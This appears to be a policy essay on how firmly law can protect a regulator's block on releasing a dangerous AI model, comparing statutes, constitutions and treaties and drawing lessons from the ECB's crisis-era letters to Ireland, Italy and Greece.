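In a hypothetical case, an AI overseer has blocked a new model because tests showed that it can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The company that built the model wants to release it. Intelligence officials tell the government that a rival state will deploy a similar model within two months, and the government wants its agencies and domestic firms to be using this one within three weeks. The overseer has heard the argument and refuses to lift the block. The country is at peace and its courts work normally.

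If the overseer rests on an ordinary statute in a parliamentary system such as Britain's, a government with a majority can change the law in a day. In April 2025, British ministers wanted control of a Chinese-owned steelworks in Scunthorpe. Parliament passed the bill they needed on a Saturday, and the King approved it at about six that evening, which allowed officials to enter the site (Mason, *British Steel law rushed through Parliament*). The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* calls such speed highly abnormal, but notes that both Houses also passed the law on Britain's future relationship with the EU within a day in December 2020. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, so a lawsuit could not restore the protections that the new law removed.

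An American president could get the block lifted without Congress. Since the *Slaughter* ruling, he can dismiss the head of almost any agency that enforces the law, so he could install an acting successor who lifts the block within a day or two. A federal judge could suspend the successor's decision if it lacked proper reasons, but someone would have to sue. American courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury, and it is hard to say who is injured when a regulator lets a company release its product.

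A constitutional rule would slow the government down if the opposition disagreed. Germany requires two-thirds of both chambers to amend its constitution, yet it changed its debt limit in 17 days in 2025 because the main parties agreed. The American Constitution is harder to amend, and its quickest amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, took 100 days from Congress's proposal to ratification. A government without the votes for an amendment could order the release by decree, but a constitutional court could suspend the decree within days.

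Now suppose the overseer is set up by a treaty like the ECB's. Each state appoints one member to a council that decides by majority. A state may dismiss its member only for serious misconduct, and the treaty's own court can annul the dismissal. Every state must agree to an amendment, and leaving takes between three months and two years under the exit clauses of comparable treaties. The government would gain at most one vote by suspending its own member. Unless the treaty contains a security exception, the government has no lawful way to get the model released in three weeks.

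It could still break the treaty that afternoon by telling the company to go ahead, and the outcome would then depend largely on how fast the court acted. The Court of Justice took a year to lift the Latvian governor's suspension, but it can act much faster. In July 2017 it ordered Poland to stop logging in the Białowieża Forest a week after the Commission asked it to. The order made an exception for public safety, which Poland cited as its reason to keep felling trees. In November the Court threatened a fine of at least €100,000 a day, and the logging largely stopped.

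| Legal basis | Who must agree to change it | Fastest likely change | Court that can step in | Quickest lawful override | Quickest unlawful override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute, parliamentary system | A majority in parliament | One day | National courts, which in Britain can't strike down an Act | An emergency Act: one day | A minister tells the company to ignore the block: same day |
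| US statute | Both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and the president | Weeks to months | Federal courts, within days if someone can sue | The president replaces the overseer's head: a day or two | The president tells the company to ignore the block and promises not to prosecute: same day |
| National constitution | Often two-thirds of parliament, sometimes states or voters too | About three weeks in Germany, over three months in the United States | A constitutional or supreme court, within days | An amendment: about three weeks if the main parties agree | A decree orders the release: same day |
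| Treaty with its own court and protected members | Every member state | Years | The treaty's court, from a week for an interim order to a year or more for a judgment | A security exception, if there is one: same day. Otherwise exit: three months to two years | The government tells the company to ignore the block: same day |

A government willing to break the law can get its way the same day, whether a statute, a constitution or a treaty protects the overseer. The legal rank of that protection changes only what the government can do lawfully. The value of a higher rank therefore depends on how much a breach would harm the government and on whether the people whose help it needs would cooperate.

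### The case for entrenchment

The government needs the company's help most of all. An emergency Act would give the company complete legal cover, so its lawyers would have no reason to object. But if a treaty still blocked the model, the company could face fines and claims for damages in every member state, and its directors could not be sure the next government would protect them. A company that sells in twenty countries might prefer to wait for the court. Civil servants and army officers would also have to decide whether to carry out an order they knew to be illegal, and the opposition could simply accuse the government of breaking the law.

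Amending a treaty also involves people who do not share the government's fear. Other states might worry more about the model than about the rival, since a system that can break into any network can break into theirs, and they would want to see the evidence. A national parliament, by contrast, hears mostly from its own government and answers to the same frightened voters. Judges from other countries are also under less pressure, because nobody at home will blame them if the rival attacks.

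The government could threaten its own member of the treaty body, but the others would be out of its reach.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes companies and countries moving faster than they think wise because none can slow the others down. It cites stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices reach a level set in advance, when everyone was calm, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. A statute can contain the same kind of rule, but a panicking parliament can repeal it.

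### The case against

The states most able to build dangerous models would probably insist on a security exception before signing, as they did with the Council of Europe's AI convention. In the hypothetical case, a minister would invoke the exception on the first day. Judges might then ask only whether the security claim was plausible, as the World Trade Organization panel did with Russia's transit restrictions, and having a rival two months behind would meet that test. If the treaty had an exit clause instead of a security exception, a nervous government could leave before the crisis, as the countries near Russia left the landmine treaty.

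Secrecy would make review harder still. The evidence about the rival would come from spies and intercepted messages, which no government wants to show to foreign judges. Latvia lost its case because it withheld its evidence, but the worst that ruling could do was return a corrupt governor to office. The judges might be more lenient if a mistake could expose a country to attack. The dispute might also never reach them, because if the government classified the test results, the overseer's members could commit a crime by describing them in a complaint. The public might not learn that a block had existed.

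The government might not need an override. It could ask the company to build a version exclusively for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which the EU's AI Act already leaves outside the overseer's authority. Domestic firms would go without the model, but the agencies worried about the rival would have it.

A treaty would also need to include the countries where companies build frontier models. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, sees no prospect of a binding agreement among the major powers, and notes that even the United States and the EU have moved further apart on AI. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, quotes President Trump's demand for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In February 2025 the United States refused to sign even the nonbinding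 declaration of the Paris AI summit because it went too far towards regulation, while Britain refused because it did too little about security. Without the countries that host frontier developers, the overseer would have few models to block, and the treaty's members could complain that it held back only them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Copies of an AI model would be harder for inspectors to count than missiles, because a model is a file that someone can hide on a disk.

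For military use, these objections seem decisive. They are weaker for commercial release, because a government would struggle to argue that national survival depends on selling the model to retailers, and a commercial release is hard to keep secret. A treaty among medium-sized countries could also help if it controlled access to their combined market, wherever the company had built the model. Entrenchment would therefore protect an overseer best in its work on commercial releases, where governments have the least reason to interfere.

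### Where the ECB comparison fails

Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so anyone can compare it with the ECB's 2% target. Benoît Cœuré, then a member of the ECB's Executive Board, relied on this to defend the bank's accountability in *Independence and accountability in a changing world* (2017), arguing that people can measure from outcomes whether the ECB has kept to its mandate.

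An AI overseer succeeds when a disaster doesn't happen. If it blocks a model, nobody learns whether the model would have done harm. If it clears a hundred models without incident, it may have judged well or been lucky. The delayed products and lost sales caused by its caution are easy to see. A government that accuses it of wasting the country's lead will have figures to quote, while the overseer will have mostly test results and arguments.

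The ECB also controls its own instrument, since commercial banks can borrow from it only at the rate it sets. An AI overseer's order to block a model works only if the company obeys or national police and courts enforce it. Bayer argues that international bodies can compel cooperation only when they control a bottleneck. The International Monetary Fund can withhold loans, and ICANN, which manages the internet's address system, can make a website's name stop working.

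Bayer proposes such a bottleneck for AI. A new treaty organisation would keep a central register of the interfaces through which advanced models connect to other software, and companies that broke the rules would lose their access keys. That could stop a public service, but an army could still run the model on a closed network, and Bayer accepts that a system with no connection could act through people. Controlling computing power looks more promising. If the overseer had to approve every very large allocation of chips, the government would need its cooperation and could not simply ignore its order. Bayer thinks chip controls could have some effect but warns that they might encourage illegal trade.

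The ECB also earns its own income, whereas most regulators need a budget or a levy that somebody else can cut. Wallsten proposes an independent research institute on AI governance with an irrevocable endowment, partly because the US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute within two years. The institute would have about fourteen scholars and cost about $12 million a year, which would require a $300 million endowment at an annual payout of 4%. A body that tests frontier models would need far more people and a great deal of computing power, so funding it from an endowment alone would take an enormous sum. A levy on the industry is more realistic, but a legislature can repeal it unless the treaty or constitution protects the levy as well.

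Investors help protect central banks because they can sell a government's bonds on the day a minister threatens the governor, which raises the government's borrowing costs without a court order. But investors may welcome a government's decision to override an AI overseer, since the company can then start selling its product. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and they argue that money on this scale is a bet on speed. Investors would probably punish an override only after something had gone wrong.

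A state can lawfully leave the euro only by leaving the whole EU, but a state that left a treaty covering only AI would lose almost nothing it wanted to keep. The drafters could give members more to lose by tying membership to something valuable, such as access to the other members' chips or customers, but this would keep a government in only if it valued that benefit more than beating its rival.

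The ECB's treaty text has been backed by all this support, so its record doesn't show how well the same words would protect a body without it. Quite similar words in Venezuela's constitution failed to protect its central bank's independence.

### A mandate that ages

Even if entrenchment did keep the overseer's rules in place for decades, rules about AI would become outdated faster than Article 123 TFEU, which has aged well because lending to governments means much the same as it did in 1992.

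Many proposals decide which models to regulate by setting a threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes two problems with this. As the technology advances, a fixed threshold covers more and more models, until it burdens small firms whose products are nowhere near the frontier. It can also miss models it should cover. Companies learned to make finished models much better at reasoning by adding a second stage of training, and many thresholds designed earlier would have missed the improved models. Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models, because companies change more slowly than their products.

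Ball also expected any given capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. At that pace, it would become about 300 times cheaper in the thirty months that the EU's euro-crisis amendment took. The AI Act deals with part of this problem by letting the Commission adjust the threshold without new legislation. Changing a threshold fixed in a treaty would require every member's consent.

### The ECB's crisis letters

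Entrenchment also protects a body that oversteps its mandate. The ECB's critics think it overstepped several times during the euro crisis, when it used its power over banks and bond markets to pressure elected governments.

Part of that power comes from emergency liquidity assistance, the last-resort loans that national central banks make to commercial banks. The Governing Council can object to such loans, and an objection can close a country's banks if they depend on the loans. By November 2010 the Irish banks owed the ECB and the Irish central bank about €140 billion, according to the ECB's *Irish letters*. That was about 85% of Ireland's annual output and a quarter of all the ECB's lending.

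On Friday 19 November 2010 the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, wrote to Brian Lenihan, the Irish finance minister. The Governing Council would authorise more emergency loans only if the government made four commitments in writing (Trichet 2010). Ireland had to ask the euro countries for financial support; agree to spending cuts, economic reforms and a restructuring of its banks; provide the capital its banks needed, partly from its own cash reserves; and guarantee repayment of the emergency loans. Trichet wanted a response before the markets opened the following week, and Lenihan replied on Sunday. The ECB did not publish the letter until November 2014, after the European Ombudsman had asked it to reconsider its refusal to do so.

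The ECB's defence is that its rules allow it to lend only to solvent banks and only against adequate collateral. Investors had already lost confidence in Ireland, so it needed outside support whatever the ECB did. This defence justifies the demands for capital and a guarantee quite well. It may also justify telling Ireland to seek a rescue, because the banks' solvency depended on a state that could no longer borrow. It is a poor justification for demanding economic reforms, which elected politicians normally decide.

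The letter to Italy went much further. On 5 August 2011, Trichet and Draghi (2011), in *un'azione pressante per ristabilire la fiducia degli investitori*, told Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi which measures the Governing Council considered essential. They wanted large-scale privatisation of local services, company-level wage bargaining, a review of the rules on hiring and firing, and stricter pension rules. They also wanted the government to balance its budget by 2013 and, if necessary, cut public employees' wages. They asked it to act by decree and have parliament ratify the measures by the end of September, and they suggested amending the constitution.

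Two days later the ECB (2011) welcomed new measures announced by Italy and Spain, and it soon began buying Italian bonds. When a newspaper printed the letter in September, Italian opposition parties complained that Berlusconi had put the country under the ECB's "trusteeship", according to the BBC's *ECB told Italy to make budget cuts*. In the ECB's *Interview with Il Sole 24 Ore* (2011), Trichet denied that there had been a bargain. "There was no negotiation," he said, and he explained that the purchases were meant to help monetary policy reach the economy.

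Trichet may have been right that nobody negotiated. Italy carried out some of the pay and pension changes only partly or not at all, and the ECB was still intervening in late September. But a prime minister who can't sell his government's bonds would hardly need to be told that the ECB's help might depend on those changes. In the same interview, Trichet said that the treaty gives responsibility for monitoring national economic policies to the Commission and the euro countries' finance ministers, so by his account the letter was outside the ECB's job.

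Greece is a harder case, because the ECB had no neutral option. In June 2015, with its rescue programme about to expire, the Greek government called a referendum on its creditors' terms. Savers were emptying their accounts, and the banks needed larger emergency loans every few days. On 28 June the Governing Council left the ceiling on these loans unchanged, as announced in the ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level* (2015). The government closed the banks the next day and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. A week later, with the banks still closed, Greeks voted to reject the terms. On 6 July the ECB kept the ceiling again and adjusted the discounts it applied to the banks' collateral.

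Draghi (2015) defended both decisions in a letter to two members of the European Parliament. He called the ECB a "rule-based institution" and explained that the value of the Greek banks' collateral depended on the state's ability to pay, which was getting worse. Earlier that year he had rejected a charge of blackmail, saying that the ECB had €104 billion at risk in Greece (The Irish Times, *Draghi defends European Central Bank's role in Greek crisis*). He had also told parliamentarians that further aid to Greece was a political decision for elected policymakers (EU Reporter, 2015).

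Draghi's defence is reasonable but incomplete. Lending more against the debts of a state about to default would have come close to monetary financing. But whether a bank is solvent and how much its collateral is worth are matters of judgment, especially when the ECB's own decision affects the answer. Either decision by the Governing Council would influence a national vote, and Greek voters could not remove any of the Council's members.

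*Two sides of the same coin?* (Mittermaier, 2017), from the campaign group Transparency International, draws on these cases to argue that the European Parliament and the president of the euro countries' finance ministers should co-sign any letter in which the ECB sets conditions for a government, and that the ECB should publish it. Cœuré answered that the ECB only explains conditions that are transparent and equal for everyone. That may be true of its collateral rules, but its letter about Italian pensions was confidential and concerned only Italy.

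Publication is the better of the two proposals. Co-signing would make politicians responsible for the letters, but it would also give them a veto over the ECB's conditions, which Article 130 is supposed to prevent. Publishing a letter immediately could start a run on the banks it mentions, so a delay of some weeks may be sensible, but four years is much too long.

An AI overseer could misuse its position in the same way. It might refuse to clear an important model until parliament passes a law on layoffs, or tell a company to change its political views if it wants a quick answer. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard division of accountability into openness, a duty to justify decisions, and the possibility of sanctions. The ECB meets the duty to justify its decisions fairly well, since its president regularly answers questions in the European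 Parliament, but the Parliament can't sanction anyone for a bad answer. If an AI overseer had the same protection, its law should at least forbid it to impose conditions that don't reduce the danger it has found, and a court should be able to annul such conditions.

### What to entrench and what to leave open

A treaty on AI could contain a few bans as specific as Article 123, which made it easy for the ECB to refuse to backstop the Ukraine loan. It might forbid publishing a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy of it) if agreed tests show that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A ban defined by the harm should stay relevant longer than one defined by computing power. The overseer would still have to judge whether a model had failed the test, but a minister who wanted it released would have to dispute the test result rather than just ask for a favour.

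The rules on who may instruct, dismiss and pay the overseer's members also belong in the treaty or constitution, since they don't depend on the state of technology. Thresholds and test methods should stay in ordinary legislation or the overseer's own rules. The ESCB Statute divides its contents roughly this way, but an AI overseer's power to block needs firmer protection than the ECB's main instruments have.

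Review dates can keep the rules from becoming outdated unnoticed. But if the rules lapse unless every state renews them, one government can end them by refusing, as Hungary threatened to do with the sanctions on Russia. It is safer to require the states to meet every two years but keep the main rules in force until they agree on new ones. Technical details such as thresholds could still expire, which would force someone to update them.

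The hardest choice is whether to include a lawful override. Britain's unused power to direct the Bank of England suggests one model, in which the government must publish its order and the order soon expires. An AI version could let the head of government suspend the overseer's block for 28 days, renewable only if two-thirds of parliament agreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record of every important decision about a frontier system, including the name of anyone who overrides a warning. The authorities could classify the record's contents but never its existence. That would partly address the secrecy problem, and a small group of security-cleared judges could examine the classified contents.

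Letting an override expire works well for interest rates, because a central bank can reverse a cut, but badly for an AI model, because nobody can recall the copies once a company has published the weights. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision exists only before the decision takes effect. A lawful override should therefore permit only uses that the overseer can end, such as running the model on the company's own servers for named customers, and never publication of the weights. The court should have to rule within days on any other attempt to get round a block, and the block should stand until the court rules. The overseer should be able to sue, as the Governing Council can when a state dismisses a governor.

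In the hypothetical case, these rules would give government agencies the model within the three weeks. The public would know who had made the decision, and after 28 days the prime minister would have to win over part of the opposition or switch the model off. Allowing 28 days is a real concession, because a model that can break into networks could do permanent damage in that time. Rost also cites a warning by the philosopher Giorgio Agamben that emergency powers tend to become normal and to grow.

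A treaty without an override would be stricter on paper, but a frightened government would have to either obey it or break it, and if it broke the treaty, it would not be bound by the publication requirements and time limits that an override can carry. An override seems the safer choice when the government generally respects its courts. The evidence for this is thin, because Britain and Canada have never used their powers to override their central banks, and neither has had to decide whether to do so while believing that a rival was two months from a dangerous weapon.
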